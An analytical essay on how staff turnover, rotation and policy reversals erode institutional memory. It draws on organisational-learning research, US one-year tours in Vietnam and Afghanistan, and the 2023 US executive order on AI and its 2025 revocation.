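# Personnel rotation, policy churn and lost institutional memory in AI governance

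## How organisations remember and how turnover makes them forget

Institutional memory is what an organisation knows beyond what any one member knows. An organisation holds this knowledge in its people, records, routines and working relationships, and can lose it. During the Vietnam War, most American officers and advisers went home after a year, and critics said that the United States therefore never accumulated experience of the war. Efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI have also lost people and changed direction. Companies have dissolved safety teams, government offices have lost their directors, and new leaders have reversed their predecessors' policies. It is unclear whether these efforts have lost experience in the same way. Such a loss would matter most for long-horizon risk reduction, meaning work whose benefit depends on several years of continuous effort, such as building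 the capacity to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

Turnover is the departure and replacement of staff for any reason, including resignation, dismissal and reorganisation. Personnel rotation is turnover in which an organisation replaces staff on a fixed schedule, as the US military did with its twelve-month tour. Policy churn is the repeated reversal or rewriting of policies before anyone can see their effects. An office can rewrite its policies repeatedly without losing any staff, or keep a policy after everyone who wrote it has left.

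### Where the memory sits

The usual starting point is a 1991 article by the management scholars Walsh and Ungson. Anderson and Sun (2010), in *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, counted more than 300 later articles that cite it. Walsh and Ungson defined organisational memory as information from an organisation's past that can bear on its present decisions. Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How do organizations remember?*, list the five stores into which Walsh and Ungson divided it: individuals' recollections; the culture, or how members habitually see problems; the logic by which the organisation turns inputs into outputs; the formal structure; and the physical workplace.

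An engineer at an office that tests AI models might remember which test gave misleading results last spring. The testing procedure also contains some of that lesson if somebody changed it afterwards, and a file may too. Argote (2011), in *Organizational learning research*, also counts social networks and the shared understanding of who knows what among the places where knowledge resides. By Argote's test, the organisation, and not just the engineer, has learned something only if colleagues can still reach the knowledge after the engineer has gone.

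Routines hold up best under turnover. Levitt and March (1988) argue in *Organizational Learning* that routines, which they define broadly to include rules, procedures, conventions, technologies and the beliefs that support them, can survive considerable turnover. But newcomers inherit "the lessons, but not the history", so they can follow a rule without having lived through the events that led to it. The Society of American Archivists' entry on *institutional memory* uses the term more narrowly, for this missing history. It means the mostly unrecorded recollections of employees, especially the stories that explain why the organisation decided as it did. A successor who knows the rule but not the story behind it will find it hard to tell when the rule has stopped making sense.

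Levitt and March point out that much experience goes unrecorded because recording it is too expensive. Some of it is also tacit knowledge, such as a sense of when a test result looks wrong, which is hard to write down and passes mainly through working together. Craft-based organisations depend on tacit knowledge more than bureaucracies do, and organisations that face complex uncertainties rely more on informal shared understandings. Teams working on AI risk probably rely heavily on both, since their methods are young and standard manuals hardly exist yet.

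People can still pass on tacit knowledge through apprenticeship or by working near each other, so a departure need not destroy it. But the teacher and pupil must overlap, and the teacher needs the time and standing to teach. Levitt and March list a large intake of new members among the conditions under which this transfer fails. Nine newcomers working with one veteran mostly don't learn how the place works, even if the files are complete, whereas one newcomer among nine veterans does.

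There is little evidence on how the stores interact. Fiedler and Welpe observed that Walsh and Ungson had cited no quantitative study of organisational memory, and that little had changed since. Their own survey of 122 respondents, mainly in consulting, finance, cars and electrical goods, linked standard procedures to better organisational memory. Codification, meaning staff putting information into a form that others could look up, accounted for the entire link. A survey of that size cannot establish much about cause, but it suggests that procedures are of limited use to memory when nobody documents the work.

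### Departures, dissolutions and reversals

When people leave, the organisation keeps its mandate, budget, files and routines, but loses their memories, their tacit skill and any trust outsiders had placed in them personally. A successor who overlaps with the person leaving can recover a good deal of what was lost, but one who arrives six months later can recover much less.

Dissolving a unit does a different kind of damage, and can do it even if nobody resigns. Suppose a company breaks up a team of twenty and moves all twenty to other departments. The company keeps their individual memories but loses their working relationships and joint routines, and the subject is no longer anybody's job. This last loss matters more than it may seem to. Levitt and March argue that organisations store their routines around responsibilities, and that people retrieve them more easily through regular channels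 and when the knowledge is recent and often used. A former team member may know exactly why a test failed two years ago but never be in the meeting where that knowledge would help.

A policy reversal can leave both the people and the unit in place. Staff who spent two years writing rules still know what they learned, though some of that knowledge is no longer useful because it concerned the details of an abandoned scheme. The organisation does lose the chance to find out whether the policy would have worked. A single reversal may be right if the policy was bad, but frequent changes alter a situation before anyone can understand it. Levitt and March conclude that the likely result is random drift rather than improvement. They recommend patience, but admit that an organisation that sticks with one approach learns less about the others.

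That loss is harder to judge when the outcome at stake is a rare disaster. Levitt and March say that events of low probability and high consequence are especially hard to learn from, because they are few and because disputes over blame obscure their lessons. A policy meant to prevent an AI catastrophe may run for years without a clear sign of success or failure, so a government that changes it every two years has very little evidence to guide each change.

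Turnover can also cause policy churn. New leaders tend to judge earlier results more harshly than the leaders who produced them did, which gives the new leaders a reason to replace the old policy. Turnover and churn should still be treated separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Better handover notes, for example, do not stop a minister from cancelling a programme.

### Knowledge as a stock

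A simple model helps with the size of the loss. Let K(t) be the useful knowledge an organisation has at the start of year t, q the amount its staff add in a year, and d the share that disappears over the year, a rate known as knowledge depreciation. Then

K(t+1) = (1 − d)K(t) + q

The stock stops changing when the yearly loss, dK, equals the yearly gain, q. That happens at K = q/d.

Suppose, for illustration, that an office loses 10% of its knowledge a year. Its stock of knowledge settles at ten years' worth of learning. If the yearly loss rises to 50%, the stock settles at two years' worth, a fifth as much, even though the staff learn as fast as before.

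The stock also falls much faster than it recovers. Starting from 10q, the office with the 50% loss rate has 6q after one year, 4q after two and 3q after three. If the loss rate returns to 10% once the stock has reached 2q, the stock is only 2.8q a year later and takes seven years to climb back above 6q, the level it fell to in the first year of heavy losses. A short period of heavy turnover can therefore keep the stock low for years afterwards.

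In this model, steady departures raise d. Dissolving a unit cuts K once and probably lowers q as well, since nobody then has the job of adding to the stock. A policy reversal leaves K unchanged but changes the task, so only part of K still applies. The model is probably too optimistic because it holds q fixed, whereas newcomers with no veterans to learn from are likely to learn more slowly.

If each posting lasts for a time T and arrivals are evenly staggered, the staff's time in post at any moment is spread evenly between zero and T, so the average is T/2. That is six months for a one-year tour and three months for a six-month command. Individual talent doesn't change this average, which also leaves out any relevant experience people may bring from earlier postings. If everyone arrives together, the average instead rises from zero to T, then returns to zero when a new group replaces them.

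### Forgetting on an assembly line

The rate d is hard to observe in a policy office, where no one can count units of knowledge. It is easier to observe in a factory, because the labour needed to make each unit shows how much the workforce has learned. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) uses such data for the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner of which Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984. The data give the direct labour hours for each plane over a period when yearly output ranged from 4 to 42 planes.

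Economists had long described aircraft production with a learning curve, on which the labour per plane falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The first 112 TriStars fit that pattern well, with labour falling about 30% per doubling. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, roughly a sixth of what the first took. The hours per plane then rose to a second peak at plane 181, finished in March 1980. An ordinary learning curve cannot explain this rise, because cumulative output never goes down.

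Benkard replaced cumulative output with a stock of experience that depreciates every month:

E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E is experience, q is the number of planes built in the month and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. The equation has the same form as the model above, with 1 − δ in place of d. Lockheed's choice of how many planes to build might have depended on the plant's productivity, so Benkard used outside influences on demand and cost, such as world GDP and the price of oil, to estimate the equation. The estimate of δ was 0.96, which leaves 61% of the experience after twelve months, a loss of 39% a year. At a constant rate of output, experience would level off at 25 months' worth of production, however long the plant had been running.

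Letting experience depreciate cut the model's squared error from 12.9 to 2.9. Benkard also tried other explanations for the rise in hours, including a strike in late 1977, speeding up the line and building two models at once. None matched the timing as well as depreciation did.

Two details of the case matter more for AI organisations than the headline rate. First, Lockheed's union contract required it to fill vacancies internally where possible and let senior workers displace junior ones during layoffs, so one opening could move people in as many as ten positions. Many of those workers stayed with the company but had to learn a new job. Reorganisation can therefore erode experience even when the headcount stays the same. Second, some experience stopped being useful when the task changed. In 1978 Lockheed began building a shorter version of the plane, the L-1011-500, and only about 70% of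 the experience gained on one version carried over to the other. The first plane of the new type needed about 25% more labour than another of the old type would have. This was a modest redesign in the same plants, so a wholly rewritten policy might make even more of its administrators' know-how obsolete.

The 39% figure should not be applied outside the factory. Benkard inferred forgetting from output and labour hours, without data on who left, so the estimate combines the effect of departures with that of forgetting by workers who stayed. It also comes from labour-intensive work with high turnover, as did the evidence from shipbuilding and service franchises, the only other industries where researchers had documented forgetting by then. Benkard thought it unlikely that forgetting matters in every industry where people learn.

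### When turnover improves what an organisation knows

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes a computer simulation in which some turnover increases what the organisation knows, whereas the discussion so far has treated departures as losses.

The simulated world has 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. Fifty people start with randomly assigned beliefs about each fact (1, −1 or no opinion). The organisation has a "code", its body of official belief, which starts out blank. In each period, people adopt the code's beliefs with a certain probability, which March calls the socialisation rate. The code also shifts towards the majority view among the people who are right about more facts than the code is. Nobody observes the facts directly, so all improvement comes from this exchange between people and the code.

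Without turnover, the exchange between people and the code eventually stops. People grow more knowledgeable but also more alike, until everyone shares all the beliefs in the code, including the wrong ones. The code can then no longer be corrected, because nobody holds a different belief that could be used to update it. Fast socialisation makes this happen sooner and leaves more errors permanently in the code.

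March then gave each person a fixed chance, in every period, of leaving and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Average individual knowledge fell sharply because newcomers knew less than the people they replaced. When people learned slowly from the code (a low socialisation rate), more turnover made the code worse, but when they learned fast, a moderate amount improved it.

A newcomer in an organisation that socialises people quickly soon adopts most of the code's beliefs but keeps a few of their own. Those few are usually no improvement, but occasionally they are right where the code is wrong. The newcomer's beliefs are then more accurate than the code's, and the organisation can use them to correct it. Veterans know more in total, but nearly all of their knowledge is already in the code, so the gain comes from newcomers' different beliefs rather than from superior ability.

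Turnover matters even more if the facts change. In another run, March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each period. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then decayed until it was no better than chance, since an organisation whose members all agree cannot detect that the facts have changed. With a 10% chance of replacement per period, the code stayed moderately accurate. AI is a plausible example because a test designed for one generation of models may be of little use for the next, and a team that has worked together for years may be slow to notice.

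March's result and Benkard's are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. Lockheed's workers were repeating a known task, where experience has almost no downside. March studied the accuracy of beliefs, which can suffer when people agree. An AI testing office does both kinds of work, so turnover could make it worse at routine tasks but better informed in the same year.

The simulation's support for turnover may not carry over to real offices. It contains no data, and its periods do not correspond to months or years, so the 10% is not a recommended rate. It also assumes that an organisation can put everything it knows into the code. *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006) drops that assumption, lets people learn directly from one another, and reports results that both extend and qualify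 March's conclusions. The benefit of turnover also depends on the code persisting while individuals come and go, and on recruits not being chosen for their agreement with it. A change of government fits these conditions badly, because it can replace many people at once with others who share a single outlook, and they may rewrite the code before learning it.

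## One-year tours in Vietnam and Afghanistan

American soldiers sent to Vietnam after 1965 normally went home after twelve months, whatever the state of the fighting. Officers also stayed a year, but most who led combat units held command for only six months. The Army replaced people one at a time, so a battalion could remain in Vietnam for years while its members came and went. In the Second World War, soldiers had gone overseas for the duration of the war, and in the Korean War the length of a tour had depended on the type of assignment.

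### Why the tour lasted a year

The one-year tour predates the large-scale American war in Vietnam. *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (Komer, 1972), a study for the research organisation RAND, traces it to peacetime tours of 13 months, which the services kept short because soldiers' families had to stay at home. In October 1961, when the Americans in Vietnam were mainly advisers to the South Vietnamese army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense apparently tried to lengthen advisers' tours from 12 months to 18 for those without their families, and from 24 to 30 for those with them. The Army objected that this was unfair to the people concerned, and its objection prevailed.

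When the United States sent ground troops to Vietnam in 1965, conscription gave the Army another reason to keep tours short. Mark DePue treats this as the main reason in a 2006 article available on HistoryNet. Draftees served two years. Training took four to six months, transport another month or two, and leave a month for each year served, which left little more than a year for Vietnam.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to enlarge the force by calling up the reserves and the National Guard. President Lyndon Johnson refused because he feared that a debate in Congress about the war would endanger his domestic programme. Without the reserves, the Army had too few units to rotate whole units home, so it had to keep them in Vietnam and replace the soldiers in them.

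The draft law still left room for a longer tour. Soon after Johnson's decision, Stanley Resor, the new Secretary of the Army, asked the Army's chief of staff to consider 15 months. Resor calculated that this would cut the number of replacements needed in Vietnam by 20% and make units more effective. The Army's staff chiefs for logistics and force development liked the idea. The chief of operations, the chief of staff, the other services and General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, opposed it. They expected longer tours to damage morale, health and enlistment. The Army kept the 12-month tour for nearly everyone but extended the tours of 130 senior officers to 19 months, so it evidently saw some value in continuity in senior posts.

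The generals had more freedom than DePue suggests in concluding that the law left them little choice. By DePue's own figures, a draftee was available for between 14 and 17 months, so Resor's proposal would have suited some draftees but not others. The draft also did not affect career officers, who were free to stay longer, or how long an officer commanded a battalion. Komer complains that even career soldiers served minimal tours.

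The generals also defended the policy on its merits. A one-year tour spread the danger among more people and gave each soldier a date to look forward to. It also responded to a medical finding described in *Army Unit Cohesion in Vietnam* (Kaplan, 1987). Researchers who studied casualties from the European campaigns of the Second World War concluded that front-line soldiers burned out after about 180 days of combat. After that, the survivors broke down more often than untested newcomers. The Army counted 927,307 cases of battle fatigue in that war and discharged 320,000 of the men affected, more than the 292,131 who died in combat.

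The 180-day finding is a good reason to limit a rifleman's exposure to combat. It has little to do with an intelligence analyst in Saigon, who could have stayed for three years without coming near that limit. The Army gave both the same twelve months for the sake of fairness, so a limit that suited the infantry also applied to jobs in which people became more useful the longer they stayed.

The six-month command had a different purpose: the services wanted as many career officers as possible to gain experience of the only war available. Westmoreland expected a short war and wanted a large pool of tested leaders in case the United States had to fight the Soviet Union. By that standard the policy worked, since a battalion that spent four years in Vietnam would train eight commanders under six-month commands and only two under two-year commands. The Army gained officers who had seen combat,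 but the battalion in Vietnam always had a commander who was fairly new to the job.

### Komer's argument about memory

Robert Komer worked on Vietnam at the White House and then ran the American organisation that supported pacification, the effort to protect and win over the rural population. In his study, he asks why the United States changed its methods so little in Vietnam even though officials understood the main difficulties fairly early. He concludes that large organisations keep doing what they already know how to do. He identifies four obstacles to learning: inertia, careers that rewarded conventional work, too little analysis of results, and a "shocking lack of institutional memory".

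Komer blames the lack of memory largely on short tours. People went home almost as soon as they had learned their jobs. Some stayed longer or came back for second and third tours, especially from 1969, but they were exceptions. He quotes the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who thought the United States had built a machine that would always be vigorous but would "never grow wiser".

According to Komer, the damage was particularly serious in intelligence and in advising the South Vietnamese. Other parts of the study suggest why. American intelligence staff concentrated on locating the enemy's regular units, as they had trained to do, and were much worse at identifying the Viet Cong's political organisation, the people who ran the insurgency village by village. A newcomer can learn to plot regiments on a map fairly quickly, but probably needs much longer to work out who gives the orders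 in a district.

Advisers had to influence officers whom they did not command, so they depended on personal relationships. The advisory effort peaked at more than 16,000 Americans in 1969, although many of these did administrative work for the advisory teams. From 1965 the best officers tended to go to American combat units, where a command helped their careers more. The advisory teams therefore got less qualified people and lost them once they had gained some experience. Longer tours would have kept experienced advisers in place for longer, but would not have brought in better qualified ones.

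Komer relies on documents and his own observations, and he admits that a participant can hardly avoid being parochial. He does not compare advisers who stayed for two or three years with those who stayed for one, which would have been the natural test. Some of his examples have little to do with turnover. He cites American neglect of what the British had learned in Malaya and the French in Vietnam as a lack of memory. In 1963, the French military attaché in Saigon told a visiting American army historian that no other American had come to see him. The Americans had never acquired this knowledge, so rotation cannot have made them lose it. Komer also quotes the view that successive generations of advisers passed on their disregard for French experience, which would mean that some bad habits survived rotation.

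The study also describes knowledge that survived in Washington but made little difference. In May 1967 analysts in the Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that sending more American troops would hardly affect the enemy's losses, because the enemy could avoid battle. They made much the same point in the debate after the Tet offensive of early 1968. President Johnson sent far fewer extra troops than the commanders wanted, but nobody ordered a new strategy. The analysts had written down their conclusions and were still there to explain them, so better memory would not have helped much while the people in charge of the strategy were unwilling to change it.

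Pacification improved between 1967 and 1971 even though its American staff still served short tours. Komer credits a single management structure, a large network of advisers and regular written reports on each district. If he is right, routines and records made up for some of the turnover. But he was judging a programme he had helped design, and he accepts that other causes contributed, including the enemy's heavy losses in 1968. Short tours are a modest part of his explanation for how the war went, since he thinks the South Vietnamese government's incapacity may have been the greatest single constraint on the United States.

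### One year's experience, repeated

John Paul Vann, one of the earliest American advisers in Vietnam, gave the complaint its best-known form. In Komer's version, Vann said that the Americans did not have twelve years' experience in Vietnam but "one year's experience twelve times over". Kaplan gives the figure as ten years and HistoryNet as nine. Vann may have repeated the line and updated the number. Komer gives no source, so the original wording is uncertain.

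The remark must exaggerate a little. Taken literally, it describes an organisation that forgets everything each year. In the simple model of knowledge as a stock, the yearly loss d would be 1, and the organisation would never hold more than the latest year's learning. But soldiers arrived in Vietnam one at a time, so most newcomers joined people who had already been there for months and had learned from others before them. More plausibly, the stock levelled off early, and the Americans understood little more in the tenth year than in the third.

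Neumann (2022), in *Lessons We Should Have Learned from Vietnam*, describes a small loss of institutional memory. Ronald Neumann, later the US ambassador to Afghanistan, was an infantry officer near the end of a tour when the company prepared to return to an area it had worked in months earlier. Nobody else in the company still knew where it had found the enemy's trails and positions, so once Neumann left, the others would have to find them again. This knowledge was hardly tacit, and a marked map could have preserved much of it. Poor records therefore contributed to the loss, as did short tours.

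Rotation within the year made the problem worse. Neumann recalls that many officers changed jobs before their twelve months were up. HistoryNet quotes a soldier who had five platoon leaders and four company commanders in a single year, more than the six-month rule alone would produce. The soldier thought the enlisted men knew more than any of their officers. Some of the platoon's memory had evidently survived among the enlisted men, but they had no authority to make a new lieutenant use it.

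### The separate complaint about cohesion

In *Crisis in Command* (1978), Richard Gabriel and Paul Savage, both army officers, made a different case against rotation, based on cohesion, the loyalty that makes members of a small unit fight for one another. In passages that HistoryNet quotes, they argued that rotation made it nearly impossible for units to have a sense of identity and strong morale. They also argued that six-month commands kept giving combat units inexperienced officers and encouraged officers to treat a command as a "ticket" to promotion.

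Weak cohesion and lost memory are separate problems, although critics of the war often treat them as one. The members of a platoon may trust each other completely and know nothing about the district they have just entered. The remedies can also conflict. Sending whole units to war and bringing them home together keeps comrades with each other, but everyone who knows the district then leaves at about the same time, and the next unit starts from nothing unless the two overlap. Replacing soldiers individually breaks up friendships but keeps most of the local knowledge in place at any moment.

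Kaplan, an artillery officer who had taught history at West Point, replied to Gabriel and Savage in the Army War College's journal. He pointed out that none of the critics had data connecting individual rotation with weaker cohesion. *Crisis in Command* had tables for almost every argument except this one, and it did not compare the soldiers of 1968 with those of 1970.

The tour lasted twelve months throughout the war, so the rotation policy alone cannot explain why cohesion collapsed late in the war. Kaplan found evidence of strong cohesion in the memoirs of men who fought during the Tet offensive and well into 1969. Veterans of the last years remembered less of it, but by then the Army was withdrawing and doing less of the fighting. Soldiers in the field relied on their unit for food, ammunition and survival. They needed it much less in the large base camps, where most of the trouble with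 drugs and discipline arose. Rotation could still have contributed, because a unit of near-strangers may hold together under fire but lose its cohesion when the danger passes.

Kaplan also argued that the one-year tour had kept psychiatric casualties well below the level of the Second World War, a benefit that several critics grudgingly accepted. But the two wars differed in much more than tour length, which weakens the comparison. American units in Europe suffered casualties equal to their full strength every 85 to 100 days of combat. If fighting in Vietnam was less intense, fewer men would have broken down whatever the tour policy.

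Kaplan's last point was that the Army had no good alternative. It could rotate whole units only after a major mobilisation of the reserves, which the President had ruled out, and longer tours would have pushed more infantrymen past the 180-day limit. This is a fair defence of the planners, but it does not show that the policy was harmless. Kaplan himself relied on memoirs and scattered studies, and acknowledged that there was no conclusive research on cohesion in Vietnam. He also hardly discussed intelligence staff or advisers, so he largely did not address Komer's argument about memory.

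### New commanders and battle deaths

Kaplan did think the six-month command was a mistake. Soldiers who had to serve a full year resented leaders who shared the risk for only half of it, and a commander with so little time was likely to want quick results. He cited a rare piece of quantitative evidence from Thomas Thayer's *War Without Fronts* (1985). Studies from 1965 and 1966 had found that, in sizable firefights, American battalions under experienced commanders suffered battle deaths at two-thirds the rate of battalions whose commanders had held the post for less than six months.

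Suppose, for illustration, that the commander's experience explained all of this large difference. Under strict six-month commands, every battalion would be in the group with the higher death rate. Under twelve-month commands, each battalion would spend half its time in the group with the lower rate, and if firefights were spread evenly over the year, the average death rate would fall by about a sixth.

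But other factors could explain part of the gap. Commanders usually served no more than six months, so those who stayed longer were not typical. Their superiors may have kept the best officers in post and removed the worst early. Many American battalions were also new to Vietnam in 1965 and 1966, so a battalion whose commander had served for eight months probably contained many soldiers who had been there just as long. The soldiers' experience might then explain more of the battalion's lower death rate than the commander's experience does. Experienced commanders may also have avoided dangerous pursuits and relied more on artillery, which would have saved lives but would not show that their battalions achieved more.

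At least one bias may have the opposite effect. Kaplan says newly arrived units usually went to quieter sectors at first, which would make inexperienced commanders look better than they were. He reports only the ratio, not the number of battalions or firefights, so chance is also hard to rule out. The comparison is suggestive, and better than anything else the two sides offered, but it cannot support a precise estimate.

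Even if the effect was real, it concerned the experience of individual commanders, not institutional memory. The two are linked by the handover, because a commander who could pass on everything learned in six months would leave a successor at no disadvantage. Part of the gap may therefore reflect knowledge that outgoing commanders could have passed on but didn't. Nobody has separated that part from the judgement that people can acquire only by doing the job.

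### The annual lobotomy in Afghanistan

The United States repeated the pattern in Afghanistan between 2001 and 2021, where most personnel left after a year or less. Congress created the office of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to oversee US spending on rebuilding there, and John Sopko led it from 2012. In *Afghanistan*, a speech at the Army War College, Sopko (2018) quoted Vann and called the routine loss of institutional memory the "annual lobotomy".

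Sopko told a Senate hearing in 2020 that about 80% of the staff of the US embassy in Kabul left each summer, and that after roughly eight years in his job he was working with his fifth ambassador, sixth commanding general and eighth head of the command that trained Afghan forces (Washington Examiner, *War auditor compares Afghan policy to 'lobotomy'*, 2020). Neumann, ambassador in the mid-2000s, lost nearly all the embassy's senior staff within three months of arriving.

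SIGAR's *Staffing the Mission* (2024) gives a concrete example of what a bad handover can cost. In 2013 new staff at the training command asked for $195.2 million in cargo trucks for the Afghan army. They did not know that the White House had already approved an identical request from their predecessors. They were also under pressure to spend money quickly, so they bought a second set of trucks that the Afghan government did not need. In 2016 another group of newcomers requested ammunition that their predecessors had already judged unnecessary. In both cases the predecessors could easily have written down what the newcomers needed to know, and the newcomers would not have needed years in Afghanistan to understand it.

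Other losses were harder to prevent by keeping good records. Advisers needed several months to win the trust of their Afghan counterparts, which on a short tour left perhaps six to nine months of useful work. The Afghans then had to start again with a new adviser, a problem for which the coalition's advisers coined the term "mentor fatigue". According to Sopko, Afghan officials learned to wait out Americans they disliked. The officials also remembered earlier dealings that each year's new advisers had not been part of, which gave the Afghans an advantage in any disagreement.

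The Army also rotated whole units through Afghanistan, as some critics of the Vietnam policy had wanted. Eight National Guard units in succession took over training the Afghan army between 2003 and 2009. Rotating whole units may have helped cohesion, but SIGAR found that the units had few standard procedures and that incoming units could not build on the relationships or lessons of earlier ones.

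Short tours also affected how people judged progress. Sopko repeated an observation by Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, that commanders in Afghanistan began a rotation by warning that the task would be difficult, thought after six months that they might be turning a corner, and left convinced that their progress was irreversible. Their successors then gave the same warning. Each commander measured success from his own arrival, so a series of tours that each seemed successful could produce little overall progress.

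Some of the forgetting had nothing to do with one-year tours. Sopko's staff in Kabul found a 1988 study that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had commissioned on American aid to Afghanistan from 1950 to 1979. Many of its findings were still relevant, but the staff could not find anyone at USAID who knew it existed. USAID had put the lessons in writing, as advocates of better records recommend. But Afghanistan then ceased to be a major concern for years, and no one had the job of remembering the study.

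Governments also discard experience on purpose. SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn* (2021) recounts that after Vietnam the Army disbanded most of its active-duty civil affairs units, which work with civilians and local governments, and that USAID's worldwide staff gradually shrank by 83%. Policymakers did not expect to fight another such war. The United States lost the specialists along with the units, so it had to rebuild much of this capacity during the war in Afghanistan, which began in 2001.

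The same report calls the reconstruction twenty one-year efforts rather than one twenty-year effort. The phrase resembles Vann's, but SIGAR applies it mainly to political timelines. Officials in Washington kept setting short deadlines, and programmes pursued results they could show before each one. The 2024 report attributes some of the short tours to these unstable timelines, because agencies that always expected to leave soon saw little reason to post people for long. If that is right, policy changes caused some of the turnover, and longer tours would not have addressed that cause.

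SIGAR doubts that longer tours would have solved the problem. Many diplomats rarely left the embassy compound, so a second year would have taught them little about the country. NATO's headquarters in Kabul had institutional memory in a few civilian analysts who had been there for seven years or more, but Jonathan Schroden, a security analyst, told SIGAR that nobody listened to them. They tended to explain why a new idea would be hard to carry out, and newcomers with only months to achieve something took this for pessimism.

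SIGAR's evidence comes largely from audits and interviews, with no comparison group of long-serving staff. It shows that handovers failed and that some failures were expensive, but not how much better the reconstruction would have gone with stable staffing. SIGAR also says that even the best staff could not have made up for a weak strategy or unachievable goals.

### What the complaint claims

Komer's complaint about Vietnam and Sopko's about Afghanistan are causal claims that hold only if four things are true. People must leave before they are fully useful, or soon afterwards. What they learned must fail to reach their successors, because nobody recorded it, nobody who knew it stayed, or nobody thought to look. The organisation must perform worse as a result, for example by repeating a mistake or ordering the same trucks twice. It must also be true that the organisation would have done better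 in the same circumstances if people had stayed longer.

A list of departures from an AI safety team or a government testing office is therefore only a starting point for judging how much knowledge was lost. The loss also depends on how long the work takes to learn, whether anyone overlapped with the people who left, and whether their successors could find and use earlier tests. An eighteen-month stay may be ample for running an established test but far too short for building relationships with AI companies. The best evidence of lost memory would be work the organisation redid because it no longer knew it had done it, or a known error it repeated.

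When leaders ignore experienced people who are still on staff, as at NATO's headquarters in Kabul, the failure does not support the complaint about short tours. The problem there is authority, and keeping staff longer will not solve it. A policy reversal is not evidence for the complaint either, since it need not involve any forgetting. Vietnam was close to the opposite case. Most Americans there left every year, yet the military strategy hardly changed until 1968.

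## The 2023 US executive order on AI and its revocation

Federal policy on AI has changed repeatedly, unlike American strategy in Vietnam. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which assigned many agencies work on the risks of AI and required developers of the largest models to report to the government. An executive order is a directive from the president to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without Congress. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order 448 days after it was signed, on the day he took office. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that restored part of it in voluntary form.

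### What the order required

Most of the order instructed agencies, but section 4.2 also placed a duty on companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could threaten national security or public safety (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and how they protected both the training and the weights from attack. They also had to submit the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until the government had written guidance on such tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on biological weapons, hacking, the manipulation of events and a model's ability to copy itself.

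Biden could require these reports without a new law because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Companies did not need permission to release a model, so a developer could release one despite an alarming test result, provided it reported the result.

Commerce had to define which models counted. Until it did, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size could train a model to the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days at full speed (10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds), or in about a month at 40% of its theoretical speed.

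Before a company begins training a model, it knows roughly how many operations the training will use, so a threshold of this kind gives the government early notice. But the number only loosely predicts what the model will be able to do, and it becomes less predictive as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computing power.

The agencies' tasks had deadlines too, mostly between 90 and 270 days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI development and red-teaming. The Department of Energy also had 270 days to plan tools for checking whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security had to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government software, then report the lessons to the White House. Other tasks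 concerned screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers would notice requests for dangerous sequences.

### What agencies had finished by January 2025

On the order's first anniversary, the Biden White House announced that agencies had completed every action due by then, more than a hundred in all. This was the administration's own count, and meeting deadlines is weak evidence that agencies reduced any risk. Some of the work was substantial. In July 2024, for example, NIST published a guide to managing the risks of generative AI and another on developing such systems securely.

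The reporting duty was less secure. Early in 2024 the White House said Commerce had started using the Defense Production Act to demand safety test results. That September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter. The bureau took public comments until October but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. A separate rule, on foreign customers who rent American computing power to train large models, was also still a proposal.

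The order's timetable ran past the end of Biden's term, because some tasks could start only after others had finished. Federal data officers had 270 days to write guidelines for checking whether government datasets could help someone build weapons, and agencies then had 180 days to check their data. If the officers used the full 270 days, the checks were due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order. Guidance on labelling the government's own content, so that the public could recognise it as genuine, would have been due in June 2025, at the end of a 600-day sequence of tasks.

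Other tasks had no end date. Regulators had to reassess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure at least once a year, and companies had to keep reporting while they built large models. These recurring tasks came closest to long-term risk reduction, since an assessment is more useful when officials can compare it with earlier ones. But the order was signed fifteen months before the end of the presidential term, which left little time for repeat reports.

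### The revocation and the review

Trump revoked the order in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, one entry in a long list of rescissions, according to a note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The revocation ended the order's instructions but did not undo what agencies had already done under them. Guides remained published, and memoranda remained in force until someone withdrew them.

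An order of 23 January 2025 directed Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security to review immediately every policy, regulation and other action taken under the 2023 order (Federal Register, 2025). Where an action conflicted with the new policy, agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so. Until those changes were final, they had to grant every exemption that the existing rules allowed. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write a new action plan.

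Such a review could have helped institutional memory, since somebody had to go through fifteen months of work before deciding what to discard. But the advisers only had to ask whether each action fitted the aim of sustaining American dominance in AI. They did not have to ask whether it had worked, or to publish their findings, so outsiders have to judge the review mainly by what happened to each product.

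Compulsory reporting was the most important requirement lost. The Commerce Department never finalized the proposed rule, and no later federal plan or order on AI restored the requirement. Agencies were also no longer required to complete unfinished tasks such as the labelling guidance, although they could still choose to.

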